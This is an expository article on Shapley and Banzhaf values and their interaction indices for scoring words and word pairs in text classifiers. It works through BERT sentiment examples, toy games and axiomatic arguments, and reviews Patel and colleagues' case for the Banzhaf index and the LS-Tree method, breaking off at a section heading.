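# Banzhaf and Shapley values for measuring word interactions in text classifiers

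## How Shapley and Banzhaf values score words and word pairs

A text classifier assigns a label to a piece of text, such as "positive" or "negative" to a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks with millions of parameters, and nobody can tell from the parameters why a given review was classified as positive. An analyst can instead hide some of the words, run the classifier again, and work out from the changes in its output how much each word mattered.

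The Shapley value and the Banzhaf value are rules for turning those changes into scores. Both come from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how much each member of a group contributes to what the group achieves. Both can score pairs and larger groups of words as well as single words, which is important for text.

Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Understand*, ran the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" through a version of the language model BERT trained to judge sentiment. The output was +0.98, clearly positive, but dropped to −0.96 when "never" was hidden. "Never" and "fails" each had a strongly negative effect alone, but a strongly positive one together. A single score for each word can't show this interaction. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, note that single-word methods give both words positive scores here, so someone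 who saw only those scores would conclude that the classifier treats "fails" as a positive word.

### Masking and marginal contributions

Masking a word means removing it from the input or replacing it with a placeholder. In BERT-type models, the placeholder can be the special token for hidden words or the one for unknown words. The words left visible form the kept set S, which game theorists call a coalition. The value function v(S) is the classifier's output when only the words in S are visible. This output is usually a logit (the raw number that a classifier computes for a label before converting it to a probability) or a log probability. The six-word sentence above has 2⁶ = 64 possible kept sets, including the empty set and the full sentence, so there are 64 values of v.

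Everything that follows takes v as given, but v depends on how words are masked. Masking can mean deleting a word, replacing it with a placeholder, or averaging the classifier's output over words that could have appeared in its place. The classifier's output may differ between these methods, so the same formula can give the same word different scores.

The marginal contribution of a word i to a kept set T is the change in output when i becomes visible, v(T+i) − v(T), where T+i means T with i added. For "never", with the other five words all visible, it is 0.98 − (−0.96) = 1.94. If "fails" is masked, the marginal contribution is the difference in output between "Her acting never to impress" and "Her acting to impress", and "never" presumably lowers the output. Each word in a text of n words has 2ⁿ⁻¹ marginal contributions, one for every kept set of the other words, so "never" has 32.

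### Two ways to average

Both values are averages of these marginal contributions, and they differ only in the weights. Write t for the number of words in T. Then, with the sums running over all kept sets T that leave out i:

Shapley value of i = Σ [t!(n−1−t)!/n!] × [v(T+i) − v(T)]

Banzhaf value of i = Σ [1/2ⁿ⁻¹] × [v(T+i) − v(T)]

The Banzhaf weight is simpler because it is the same for every kept set. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) rewrites the Shapley weight in a clearer form, as 1 divided by the product of n and the number of kept sets of size t. Each size from 0 to n−1 therefore gets a total weight of 1/n, which the kept sets of that size share equally.

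Each value is also the expected change in the classifier's output when word i is added to a random set of kept words, and *Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (2015) contrasts the two ways of drawing that set. For the Banzhaf value, a separate fair coin toss decides whether to keep each of the other words. For the Shapley value, all the words are put in a random order, and the kept words are those that come before i. Word i is equally likely to take any position in that order, so all sizes of kept set count equally.

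For a word in the six-word sentence, the weights come out as follows.

| Other words visible | Number of kept sets | Shapley weight per set | Banzhaf weight per set | Shapley total | Banzhaf total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 3.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 1/30 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 15.6% |
| 2 | 10 | 1/60 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| 3 | 10 | 1/60 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 31.3% |
| 4 | 5 | 1/30 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 15.6% |
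| 5 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/32 | 16.7% | 3.1% |

Adding "never" to the rest of the sentence changes the classifier's output by 1.94, which contributes 1.94/6, about 0.32, to the word's Shapley value and 1.94/32, about 0.06, to its Banzhaf value.

The two values' weights differ much more in longer texts. In a 101-word review, each word has 100 others around it, and the Shapley value gives each possible number of other words kept, from 0 to 100, a weight of 1/101. The Banzhaf value weights each number by the probability of getting that many heads in 100 fair coin tosses. About 96 percent of the Banzhaf weight therefore falls on sets that keep 40 to 60 of the other words, compared with 21 percent of the Shapley weight. Sets that keep at most 10 or at least 90 of them carry 22 percent of the Shapley weight and less than one part in 10¹⁶ of the Banzhaf weight.

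For all but very short texts, a word's Banzhaf value therefore describes its effect when roughly half of the surrounding text is missing, and the classifier's behavior on the nearly intact review has little influence. The Shapley value does account for the nearly intact review, but it gives equal weight to the nearly empty one, where only two or three words remain among a hundred placeholders. Neither mixture is obviously the right one for explaining the classification of a real text. The Banzhaf value keeps each of the other words with probability one half, but the *weighted* Banzhaf indices studied in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (2010) let the analyst choose that probability.

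### Where the two values came from

Lloyd Shapley published his value in 1953 as a way to determine how much each player should get when a group earns something together. The Banzhaf value comes from the study of voting and measures how often a voter's choice decides the outcome if all combinations of the other votes are equally likely. Lionel Penrose proposed it in 1946, but it went largely unnoticed until the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at it independently in 1965.

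Banzhaf's example was the county board of Nassau County, New York. As he described the rules (the real ones differed a little), six representatives held 9, 9, 7, 3, 1 and 1 votes, and a motion needed 16. Any two of the three largest members could pass a motion, but one of them could not, even with all three small members. The votes of the small members therefore never affected the outcome. If v is 1 when a motion passes and 0 when it fails, each large member has a Banzhaf value of 1/2, because their vote is decisive exactly when the other two large members disagree, which happens in half of all combinations. Each large member has a Shapley value of 1/3. Both values are zero for the small members.

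### Efficiency and 2-efficiency

The main formal difference between the Shapley and Banzhaf values is that only the Shapley value is *efficient*, meaning that its scores always add up to the output on the full input minus the output on the empty one. In the Nassau example, the Shapley values add up to 1, which is the output when everyone votes yes minus the output when nobody does, while the Banzhaf values add up to 1.5. Students of voting often rescale the Banzhaf values to sum to 1, but the formula above doesn't include that step.

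Now suppose the two members with 9 votes merge into a single member with 18, who can pass or block any motion alone. The merged member has a value of 1 under both rules. The two members' separate Banzhaf values also sum to 1 (1/2 + 1/2), but their Shapley values sum to only 2/3. The Banzhaf value, unlike the Shapley value, satisfies *2-efficiency*, which means that when two players merge, the merged player gets the sum of what the two had before.

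For an explanation of a text, efficiency means that the word scores add up to the difference between the classifier's output on the full text and its output on the baseline. If the logit for "positive" is 3.0 on a full review and −0.5 on the fully masked one, the Shapley values of the words sum to exactly 3.5. This is convenient for a reader who wants to know where the 3.5 came from. However, the baseline is the classifier's output on a row of placeholders or an empty input, which is unlike anything a person would write, so fully accounting for the difference from it is less useful than it may sound.

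2-efficiency concerns how the text is divided into units. An analyst may treat "never fails" as one unit, masked or visible as a whole, or a model may split an unusual word into two pieces. The Banzhaf value of the whole unit equals the sum of its two parts' values, so the choice doesn't affect that total, though it can with Shapley values. The guarantee covers only the merged pair, so the scores of other words may still change. It also doesn't apply to merging three words at once. If an effect of size 1 appears only when three particular words are all visible, each has a Banzhaf value of 1/4, because the other two are both visible in a quarter of the kept sets. These values sum to 3/4, but the three words merged into one unit score 1.

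These two properties are enough to tell the values apart completely. Grabisch and Roubens (1999), in *An axiomatic approach to the concept of interaction among players*, start from three requirements that both values meet:

- Linearity: the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each.
- Dummy: a word that always adds the same amount, whatever else is visible, gets that amount as its score.
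- Symmetry: relabelling the words does not alter the scores.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies the three axioms and efficiency, a result they take from Robert Weber. Replacing efficiency with 2-efficiency makes the Banzhaf value the only such rule.

Their proof of the second result shows why the weights are equal. Linearity, dummy and symmetry together force any score to be a weighted sum of marginal contributions, with weights that total 1 and depend only on the size of the kept set. When the scores of words i and j are added, the term v(T+i), the output with i visible and j masked, occurs twice, once with a plus sign as the result of adding i to T, and once with a minus sign as the starting point for adding j. After i and j merge, no input contains one without the other, so these two occurrences must cancel, which happens only if the weight for kept sets of size t equals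 the weight for size t+1. Since this holds for every t, all 2ⁿ⁻¹ kept sets have the same weight, 1/2ⁿ⁻¹.

### From words to pairs and larger groups

A word's value is an average over many situations, and it does not show why that average is high or low. Grabisch and Roubens noted that, for players in general, individual values do not show that two players can achieve little separately but a lot together. Detecting this requires a measure of how the effect of one player depends on the presence of the other.

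The natural building block is the discrete derivative for a pair. For words i and j and a kept set T that contains neither, it is

v(T+i+j) − v(T+i) − v(T+j) + v(T).

This is the marginal contribution of i when j is visible, minus its marginal contribution when j is masked. Swapping i and j gives the same number. If the two words act independently, it is zero. In the example, let T be "Her acting … to impress". "Never" adds 1.94 when "fails" is visible. If "never" lowers the output when "fails" is masked, the discrete derivative for the pair is larger than 1.94. The interaction can be negative even when both words are positive. For example, if either of two words of praise is enough for a positive verdict, their interaction is negative because the second adds little once the first is there.

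The definition extends recursively to larger groups. The discrete derivative of three words is the derivative of two of them when the third is visible, minus the derivative of the same two when the third is masked. In general, the derivative of a group S at a kept set T is the sum of v(T+L) over all subsets L of S, with a plus sign if L leaves out an even number of the words in S and a minus sign if it leaves out an odd number. For each T, computing the derivative takes four classifier outputs for a pair, eight for a triple, and 2ˢ for a group of s words.

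An interaction index combines these derivatives over all T into one score for the group. Toshiaki Murofushi and Shigeru Soneda had proposed such a score for pairs, in work on decisions with several criteria. Michel Grabisch generalised it to groups of any size, and Marc Roubens developed a parallel version from the Banzhaf value. With s for the number of words in S, and the sums over all kept sets T of the other words, Grabisch, Marichal and Roubens, in *Equivalent Representations of Set Functions*, give the two as:

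Shapley interaction index of S = Σ [t!(n−s−t)!/(n−s+1)!] × (discrete derivative of S at T)

Banzhaf interaction index of S = Σ [1/2ⁿ⁻ˢ] × (discrete derivative of S at T)

The Banzhaf and Shapley interaction indices use the same weighting schemes as the values for single words. The Banzhaf index weights every kept set of the remaining words equally, while the Shapley index gives each set size the same total weight. For a pair in the six-word sentence, there are 16 kept sets of the other four words. The Banzhaf index gives each set a weight of 1/16, and the Shapley index gives each of the five sizes a total weight of 1/5. When S is a single word, both formulas reduce to the values above.

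Grabisch and Roubens supplied the axioms in 1999. Linearity, dummy and symmetry extend easily to groups of words, but many indices satisfy them, so one more axiom has to link groups to single words. For a pair, it says that when words i and j are merged into one unit, the unit's value should equal the value of i in the text without j, plus the value of j in the text without i, plus the interaction between them. If the value of "never fails" as a unit is greater than the sum of the values "never" and "fails" each have in the other's absence, the difference is their interaction. Extending the Shapley value this way gives the Shapley interaction index, and extending the Banzhaf value gives the Banzhaf interaction index.

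The single-word Shapley values already add up to the difference in v between the full and the fully masked text, so the total generally no longer matches that difference once the pair scores from the Shapley interaction index are added. Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022) criticise the index for this loss of efficiency in *Faith-Shap*. They build alternative indices from the fact that Shapley and Banzhaf values are also coefficients of a best-fitting additive approximation to v. A pair score from either the Shapley or the Banzhaf interaction index is best read as a separate measurement of how two words depend on each other, and should not be added to the word scores. The Banzhaf interaction index does keep a generalised form of 2-efficiency.

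### Möbius coefficients

There is a second way to write all of this, and it makes the two rules much easier to compare. The Möbius coefficient a(S), which game theorists also call the Harsanyi dividend, is the part of the output that appears only when all the words in S are visible. For the empty set it is v of the fully masked text. For a single word it is the change when that word alone becomes visible. For a pair it is whatever the two words produce together beyond the baseline and their two separate effects, and so on upwards. Formally, a(S) is the discrete derivative of S at the empty kept set. The output on any masked text is then the sum of the coefficients of all groups that are entirely visible:

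v(S) = Σ a(T), over all T contained in S.

Kang and colleagues' 2024 analysis of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" consists of such coefficients. The coefficients for "never" and "fails" alone are negative, and the coefficient for the pair is strongly positive. All the coefficients sum to +0.98. Masking "never" removes the coefficients of every group that contains it, and the remaining coefficients sum to −0.96, so the groups containing "never" contribute 1.94 in total.

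In these terms the interaction indices become, as Grabisch and colleagues set out,

Shapley interaction index of S = Σ a(T)/(|T|−|S|+1)

Banzhaf interaction index of S = Σ a(T)/2^(|T|−|S|)

where both sums run over all groups T that contain S, and |T| is the number of words in T. The denominators follow from the random experiments described earlier. Say T has k words beyond those in S. The coefficient a(T) enters the discrete derivative of S only when all k of them are visible. With a fair coin for each word, that happens with probability 1/2ᵏ. In a random order, with S treated as one block, all k words come before S with probability 1/(k+1), since each of the k+1 items is equally likely to be last.

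Both denominators are 1 for k = 0 and 2 for k = 1. At k = 2 the Shapley index includes 1/3 of the coefficient and the Banzhaf index includes 1/4, and by k = 9 these fractions are 1/10 and 1/512. When S is a single word, the formulas also show that the Shapley value is efficient, because it divides each a(T) equally among the |T| words in T and the shares add up to the full coefficient. The Banzhaf value gives each word in T a share of 1/2^(|T|−1), so a group of five words receives 5/16 of the coefficient in total.

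The formulas also explain why "fails" gets a positive score. Under either rule, its value is its own negative coefficient, plus half of the coefficient it shares with "never", plus smaller shares of the coefficients for larger groups. If the pair's coefficient is large enough, half of it outweighs the negative coefficient and the score is positive. The pair's interaction index includes the full pair coefficient under both rules.

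## Small examples where the two scores agree and disagree

The Shapley and Banzhaf rules give a word the same share of a Möbius coefficient when the coefficient involves at most one other word, and different shares when it involves more. Four examples, all small enough to check by hand, show the effect of this difference. In two of them, one rule gives a pair of words an interaction score of zero and the other does not.

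### Two negations in one phrase

Suppose a sentiment classifier has these invented Möbius coefficients on the text "not bad, not boring". Each "not" alone has −0.5, each adjective alone has −1, and each "not" together with its own adjective has +3. The classifier's output on "not bad" alone is therefore −0.5 − 1 + 3 = 1.5. Two such phrases would reach 3.0 if their effects added up, but a second compliment adds less than the first, so the group of all four words has −1.2. Every other coefficient is zero, including the one for the fully masked text. The output on the full text is therefore 3.0 − 1.2 = 1.8.

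The other three words form eight kept sets, and "bad" makes these marginal contributions to them:

| Other words visible | Marginal contributions of "bad" | Average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 | 2, −1, −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2, 2, −1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

"Bad" lowers the output by 1 when its "not" is missing and raises it when its "not" is visible. The Shapley value is the average of the last column, 0.2. The Banzhaf value is the average of the eight separate contributions, 2.8/8 = 0.35.

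The Möbius coefficients give the same numbers faster. The Shapley value of "bad" is −1 + 3/2 − 1.2/4 = 0.2, and its Banzhaf value is −1 + 3/2 − 1.2/8 = 0.35. "Boring" has the same scores, and each "not" has a Shapley value of 0.7 and a Banzhaf value of 0.85. The four Shapley values add up to 1.8, the full output. The Banzhaf values add up to 2.4 because each includes only an eighth of the −1.2, so together they include only half of it.

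For the pair "not bad", the discrete derivative is 1.8 when both of the other words are visible and 3 otherwise. The Shapley interaction index averages over the three possible numbers of visible other words, which gives (3 + 3 + 1.8)/3 = 2.6. The Banzhaf interaction index averages over the four possible sets of visible other words, which gives (3 + 3 + 3 + 1.8)/4 = 2.7. "Bad" and "boring" interact only through the four-word coefficient, and their pair has a Shapley score of −0.4 and a Banzhaf score of −0.3.

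An analyst would draw the same conclusions from either set of scores: the two negated phrases carry the verdict, and they overlap a little.

### When the scores have to agree

Without the −1.2, the two rules would have agreed exactly. The general rule follows from the Möbius formulas for the two indices, which Grabisch and Labreuche (2016), in *A note on the Sobol' indices and interactive criteria*, also give. Their divisors, k+1 and 2ᵏ for a coefficient with k further words, are equal only for k = 0 and k = 1. The scores of single words therefore agree if no interaction exceeds order two, and the scores of pairs agree if none exceeds order three. (They can also agree by luck, if the effects of larger groups cancel.)

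Tsai and colleagues describe both indices in terms of the probability p of keeping each of the other words. Let D(p) be the pair's expected discrete derivative at that probability. The Banzhaf index is D(1/2), and the Shapley index is the average of D(p) as p runs from 0 to 1. A coefficient with k further words contributes a multiple of pᵏ to D(p), and pᵏ averages 1/(k+1) over that range and equals 1/2ᵏ at the midpoint. If no coefficient has more than one further word, D is a straight line, so its average equals its midpoint value and the two indices agree. They can differ only if D is curved, meaning that the interaction changes unevenly as more of the text is kept.

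A single coefficient can separate the two scores by at most 11/80 of its size (about 14 percent). The gap is 1/12 of the coefficient at k = 2, peaks at k = 4, and then shrinks. But a long text can have many high-order coefficients, whose gaps can add up, and even a small gap matters when one score is close to zero.

### Any k of n words

Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020) argue for the Banzhaf interaction index in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*. One of their examples is a classifier that outputs 1 if at least k of n features are present and 0 otherwise. In text, this could be a spam filter that flags a message containing at least k suspicious words.

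The discrete derivative of a pair then depends only on how many of the other words are visible. If k−2 are visible, the filter reaches the threshold only with both words of the pair, so the derivative is +1. If k−1 are visible, either word is enough and the second adds nothing, so the derivative is −1. Otherwise it is 0.

The Shapley index gives each number of other words the same total weight, 1/(n−1), so the +1 and the −1 cancel. Every pair scores exactly zero for every k from 2 to n−1. The Banzhaf index counts kept sets. Writing C(m, r) for the number of ways to choose r words out of m, its score is

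[C(n−2, k−2) − C(n−2, k−1)] / 2ⁿ⁻².

Suppose the filter looks for "free", "cash", "winner" and "prize". If any two words trigger it, the derivative for the pair "free" and "cash" is +1 when neither "winner" nor "prize" is visible, −1 when exactly one of them is (which happens in two kept sets), and 0 when both are. The Banzhaf score is (1 − 2)/4 = −1/4. If triggering the filter takes three words, the derivative is 0 when neither is visible, +1 when exactly one is, and −1 when both are, so the score is +1/4. The score is negative at the low threshold because suspicious words tend to substitute for one another, and positive at the high threshold because they tend to trigger the filter only in combination.

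The Shapley scores barely distinguish a filter that needs two words from one that needs three. For both filters, each word has a Shapley value of 1/4, every pair scores 0, and every triple scores −1/2. Only the score for all four words differs, at 3 for the two-word filter and −3 for the three-word filter. The single-word Banzhaf values are also the same for both filters, at 3/8, but the Banzhaf pair scores differ.

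The Banzhaf score changes sign at 2k = n+1, where the two binomial counts are equal. Patel and colleagues print the change at 2k = n+3, which would make the score of the three-out-of-four filter negative, but direct counting gives +1/4. This looks like an off-by-one error, since their formula would be correct for a filter that needs k−1 words. It doesn't affect their main point, that the Banzhaf index is nonzero for an interaction where the Shapley index is zero.

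However, the Banzhaf score is also zero when 2k = n+1, as with two words out of three. This majority example comes from Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2020), who used it in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* to criticize the Shapley interaction index. They found it odd that no pair in a three-feature majority has any interaction while the triple scores −2. The objection applies equally to the Banzhaf index, which must give the same pair scores because three words can have no interaction above order three, and which also gives the triple −2. A pair has a derivative of +1 when the third word is missing and −1 when it is visible, and averaging these with equal weight gives zero. A zero pair score can therefore mean that two words act independently, or that they interact in opposite ways in different contexts.

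Dhamdhere and colleagues propose an alternative, the Shapley-Taylor index, which gives each pair in a majority an equal share of the output, 2/(n(n−1)). For the spam filter with four words, that is 1/6 per pair, whether the threshold is two or three. Patel and colleagues object that the index loses the sign of the interaction, as it does for the spam filter.

### Diminishing returns among eleven players

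Tsai and colleagues describe eleven people who may work on a task that needs at least two of them. In a group of two or more, each person adds 1 to the payoff and each pair subtracts p because the two may not get along. The payoff for s people is therefore s − p·s(s−1)/2, and it is 0 for a group of fewer than two. A textual counterpart would be a review with eleven words of praise, where one such word alone doesn't change the classifier's output and each additional word changes it a little less.

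For p = 0.1, two people working together produce 1.9 and one person alone produces nothing, so the pair's derivative is 1.9 when nobody else is present. When one other person is present, each member of the pair could already have worked with that person, and the derivative is 2.7 − 1.9 − 1.9 + 0 = −1.1. With two or more others present, the derivative is −0.1, which comes only from the friction between the pair.

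| Others present | Derivative | Shapley weight | Banzhaf weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9 | 1/10 | 1/512 |
| 1 | −1.1 | 1/10 | 9/512 |
| 2 to 9 | −0.1 | 8/10 | 502/512 |

The Shapley index is (1.9 − 1.1 − 0.8)/10 = 0. The Banzhaf index is (1.9 − 9.9 − 50.2)/512, or about −0.114 (Tsai and colleagues print −0.113). For any p, the Shapley index is 0.1 − p and the Banzhaf index is −p − 7/512. With p = 0.05, the Shapley index is positive, even though any two people get in each other's way as soon as two others are there.

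This does not show up in the single-player scores. At p = 0.1, each player has a Shapley value of 0.5 and a Banzhaf value of about 0.51.

Tsai and colleagues expect a pair score close to −p, and the Banzhaf index comes much closer to that than the Shapley index does. But their expectation already favors the Banzhaf index, because it describes how two people affect each other in a team of reasonable size and leaves out the requirement that someone else be present. That requirement dominates in cases with at most one other person, which get 20 percent of the weight in the Shapley index and 2 percent in the Banzhaf index. For a text, those cases are fragments of at most three words. An analyst who doesn't care what the classifier does with such fragments has good reason to prefer the Banzhaf score of −0.114 to the Shapley score of 0.

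The requirement for a second person is also what separates the two scores mathematically. If a person working alone produced 1, there would be no interactions above order two, and both pair scores would be exactly −p. Setting the payoff of a lone worker to 0 adds coefficients at every order up to eleven. (Tsai and colleagues list the game among those of order two, but if that were right the pair scores could not differ.)

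### An output that needs all ten words

The Banzhaf rule does badly on an output that depends on many words at once. For example, a classifier might recognise the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities*, "It was the best of times, it was the worst", by outputting 1 if all ten words are visible and 0 if any is missing. Its only nonzero Möbius coefficient is the one for all ten words, which is 1.

In this example, the classifier outputs 1 when all ten words of a text are kept and 0 otherwise. Each word has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/2⁹ = 1/512. The Banzhaf value is small because adding a word changes the output for only one of the 512 subsets of the other nine words, the one that contains them all. The ten Banzhaf values add up to about 0.02, although the full text produces an output of 1. For each pair of words, the Shapley score is 1/9 and the Banzhaf score is 1/2⁸ = 1/256.

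Banzhaf values may also rank the words wrongly, which would matter more than a low total. Suppose the text has an eleventh word that adds 0.01 to the output regardless of which other words are visible. Both rules score this word at 0.01 and leave the scores of the other ten unchanged. The eleventh word is then about five times as important as any word of the quotation by Banzhaf values, but only a tenth as important by Shapley values. Rescaling the Banzhaf values to add up to the full output wouldn't change their order.

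Redundancy has the same effect and is probably more common in reviews. If any one of ten words of praise makes the output 1, each word again has a Shapley value of 1/10 and a Banzhaf value of 1/512, and the pair scores are −1/9 and −1/256. Masking half of the words at random nearly always leaves some praise visible, so adding another word rarely changes the output.

It is less clear which numbers are right in this case. *Dimensions of Power* (Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such scores for explaining AI systems, includes a simpler measure, the drop in output when a single feature is removed from the full input. For the Dickens classifier, this drop is 1 for every word, and for the redundant review it is 0. The Shapley and Banzhaf values do not distinguish the two cases, but the signs of their pair scores do. Naudot and colleagues write that the weights reflect an assumption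 about which kept sets are more likely or more relevant. For the Dickens classifier, the only kept sets that matter are the full text and the texts with one word missing. The Shapley value gives the step between them a tenth of its weight, and the Banzhaf value gives it almost none.

### The axiomatic argument for the Banzhaf interaction index

Patel and colleagues don't rest their case on examples. They think that people should argue about which properties an explanation must have, and then use whatever method has them. They ask for four:

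- Symmetry, as in the axioms for single words.
- The limit condition: the score for the group of all the words in the text is that group's Möbius coefficient.
- Monotonicity: if a group's discrete derivative is at least as large for one classifier as for another at every kept set, and larger at some, its score is higher for the first classifier. If the derivatives are all equal, so are the scores.
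- Generalised 2-efficiency: when words i and j merge into one unit, the interaction of that unit with any other group of words is the sum of the interactions that i and j had with the group.

Patel and colleagues prove that the Banzhaf interaction index is the only index that satisfies all four axioms. Grabisch and Roubens had characterised it with six axioms, and Patel's group replaces three of these, including linearity and dummy, with monotonicity.

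The core of the proof concerns an output that, like the Dickens classifier's, has a single nonzero coefficient c, belonging to some group of words. The limit condition gives the whole group a score of c. Merging two of its words leaves a group that still contains everything the output depends on, so the merged group also scores c. By 2-efficiency, this c is the sum of the scores of two smaller groups, each lacking one of the two words. These scores are equal by symmetry, so each is c/2. Another merger shows that groups with two words fewer score c/4, and so on down to single words. The rest of the proof extends this to outputs with any number of coefficients.

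This halving also produced the 1/512. Keeping scores consistent under merging therefore means giving a word in a ten-word interaction almost no credit for it.

The Shapley interaction index satisfies symmetry, the limit condition and monotonicity. It fails only 2-efficiency, so the argument for preferring Banzhaf depends entirely on how the scores behave when two tokens are merged into one. Patel and colleagues give the example of "isn't", which some programs split into "is" and "n't".

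In the text "not bad, not boring", merging "not" and "bad" into a single unit preserves the sum of their Banzhaf values but not of their Shapley values. The unit's Banzhaf value is 1.5 − 1.2/4 = 1.2, which equals the sum of the separate values, 0.85 + 0.35. Its Shapley value is 1.5 − 1.2/3 = 1.1, but the separate values add up to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9. The unit's interaction with "boring" is −0.6 under both rules. The separate interactions of "not" and "bad" with "boring" are −0.3 each under Banzhaf, which also total −0.6, but −0.4 each under Shapley, which total −0.8.

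How much this should matter depends on why the units changed. It would be awkward if the total depended on how a program splits "isn't", which is an accident of software. An analyst who treats a phrase as one unit, however, has chosen to do so. Naudot and colleagues point out that regrouping features creates a different game, and they warn against comparing scores across groupings. On that view, there is no reason to expect 1.1 and 0.9 to match, because one game includes or omits the phrase as a whole, while the other includes or omits each word separately.

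Patel and colleagues also argue from approximation, using a theorem by Peter Hammer and Ron Holzman. If we fit a degree-two polynomial to the classifier's output over all masked versions of a text, using least squares and counting every version equally, the coefficient of each pair is its Banzhaf interaction index. The same is true of triples in a degree-three polynomial. But it is true only of the largest groups in the polynomial. In a fit with pairs, the coefficients of single words are generally not their Banzhaf values, and the Faith-Banzhaf index uses the fitted coefficients instead. The argument also assumes that every masked version should have equal weight, which is where the Shapley and Banzhaf rules differ.

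### What Patel and colleagues found on film reviews

The text experiments in the paper changed between versions. In the first, from June 2020, Patel and colleagues trained a random forest (a classifier that combines many decision trees) on film reviews from the website IMDB. It classified 73 percent of test reviews correctly. They reported Banzhaf scores for three phrases, only as signs and rough sizes:

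| Phrase | First word | Second word | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| not bad | negative | negative | high positive |
| not funny | negative | positive | negative |
| very bad | low positive | negative | high negative |

The March 2021 revision switched to a version of BERT with 89 percent accuracy on the same kind of reviews. Each word was a feature, and an empty sentence was the baseline. The main example is a lukewarm review of a science-fiction film that ends "it is not a bad movie", which BERT classified as positive. "Not" and "bad" had weak Banzhaf scores alone but a strong positive interaction. In other reviews, "couldn't" and "stop" together raised the output, although neither had much effect alone. "Stopped" and "mediocre" were both strongly negative but had a positive interaction, because the second negative word had less effect once the first was there.

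For comparison, Patel and colleagues ran LIME, a popular method that fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on altered versions of a text and gives one score per word. LIME cannot show that "not bad" is praise. (What it gave "not" in the main example is uncertain, since the introduction describes a strong negative score and the account of the experiment a strong positive one.)

These experiments are good evidence that pair scores are useful, but they cover only a handful of chosen reviews, and on text the only comparison is with LIME. They don't show that the Banzhaf interaction index explains reviews better than the Shapley one. Under the rule for pairs, the two indices would give "not bad" different scores only if the classifier had interactions of at least four words.

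For the comparison with the Shapley interaction index, Patel and colleagues used census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. They merged two features that hold the same information, education level and education number. For one person, the Shapley interaction with marital status was −0.032 for the level and 0.123 for the number, which add up to 0.091. After the merger it was 0.161. They conclude that the Shapley index gave the merged feature far too much influence. But 0.091 is the correct answer only for someone who already accepts 2-efficiency, so the result shows how far the Shapley index departs from that axiom but can't support the axiom itself. The departure can be large in practice, since the merged score here was more than three quarters above the sum.

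To test monotonicity, Patel and colleagues altered a small decision tree so that marital status and capital gains interacted more strongly. The Shapley and Banzhaf scores both rose, as they should. Only a third method, which compares the full input with a single altered version, failed to respond.

### The objection that the scores have no fixed total

Tsai and colleagues object that the Banzhaf interaction index, like the Shapley one, lacks efficiency. They argue that the scores can become hard to interpret when they don't have to add up to a fixed total. In their example, the eleven-player game with p = 0.2, each player has a Banzhaf value of only 0.009 and each pair has an interaction of −0.213. These scores suggest that teamwork can only do harm, even though every team of two to ten people has a positive payoff.

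This is a fair criticism of anyone who reads the word and pair scores together, but the Shapley interaction index is just as misleading. In the same game, it gives 0 for each player and −0.1 for each pair. For the ten-word quotation, the Shapley scores of the 45 pairs add up to 5, five times the output. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticise this inflation, which grows with the number of words the output needs. The 45 Banzhaf scores add up to 0.18. Shapley's advantage in this respect applies only to single words.

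Patel and colleagues deliberately gave up efficiency. They prefer the limit condition, which they compare to gradient-based explanations, where a score measures how fast the output changes and the scores don't have to add up to a total. But the limit condition only fixes the score for the interaction among all the words at once. Nobody would calculate that score for a 200-word review, so in practice the Banzhaf scores have no comparable constraint.

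Other researchers have changed the Shapley index so that its scores add up to the model's output, and *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes two such changes. The Shapley-Taylor index divides the output among groups up to a chosen size. The n-Shapley values keep the original Shapley interaction scores for the largest groups and adjust the scores of smaller groups to make the total correct.

Efficiency has its own drawback, because the scores then depend on the maximum group size the analyst chooses. Suppose a classifier outputs c only when three particular words are all present. The Shapley-Taylor index gives each pair c/3 if pairs are the largest groups in the explanation, and 0 if triples are included, since the triple then gets the whole c. The Shapley and Banzhaf interaction indices give each pair c/2 either way. (Patel and colleagues report c for the Banzhaf score, but their own formula gives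 c/2.) Tsai and colleagues consider it a weakness that these two indices don't depend on the maximum group size. But this is convenient for an analyst who wants to know how strongly "not" and "bad" interact, because adding triples to the explanation doesn't change the answer.

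## The LS-Tree method: Banzhaf values on a parse tree

Computing an exact Banzhaf value takes 16 classifier outputs for "not bad, not boring" and about a million for a sentence of 20 words, most of them for subsets of words that no reader could interpret. In *LS-Tree*, Chen and Jordan (2019) proposed running the classifier only on the subsets that are grammatical phrases, and extending the Banzhaf value to that much smaller collection. They published this a year before Patel and colleagues argued for the Banzhaf interaction index, and believed it was the first method to measure interactions between words in any language classifier.

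### One score per word

A constituency parse tree divides a sentence into phrases, those phrases into shorter ones, and so on down to single words. The tree for "not bad, not boring" has seven nodes, with the whole text at the top, "not bad" and "not boring" below it, and the four words at the bottom. LS-Tree runs the classifier once for each node, with only that node's words visible, and subtracts the output for the fully masked text from each result. Chen and Jordan used the log probability of one class as the output.

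The method then looks for one score per word, such that the scores in each phrase add up as nearly as possible to the output on that phrase. It does this by least squares. With S running over the nodes of the tree, the scores minimise

Σ [v(S) − v(∅) − (sum of the scores of the words in S)]²

In the earlier invented example, no four word scores can add up to the classifier's output at all seven nodes, because the outputs for "not" and "bad" alone sum to −1.5, while the output for "not bad" is +1.5. The least-squares fit gives each "not" a score of 0.61 and each adjective 0.11, compared with Banzhaf values of 0.85 and 0.35.

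A tree over n words has at most 2n−1 distinct nodes, so a 20-word sentence needs at most 39 runs of the classifier, plus one for the fully masked text. But more than half of those nodes are single words, and the Banzhaf value gives almost no weight to texts with only one of 20 words visible. Relating the classifier's outputs on these nodes to Banzhaf values therefore requires an argument.

### The best linear fit

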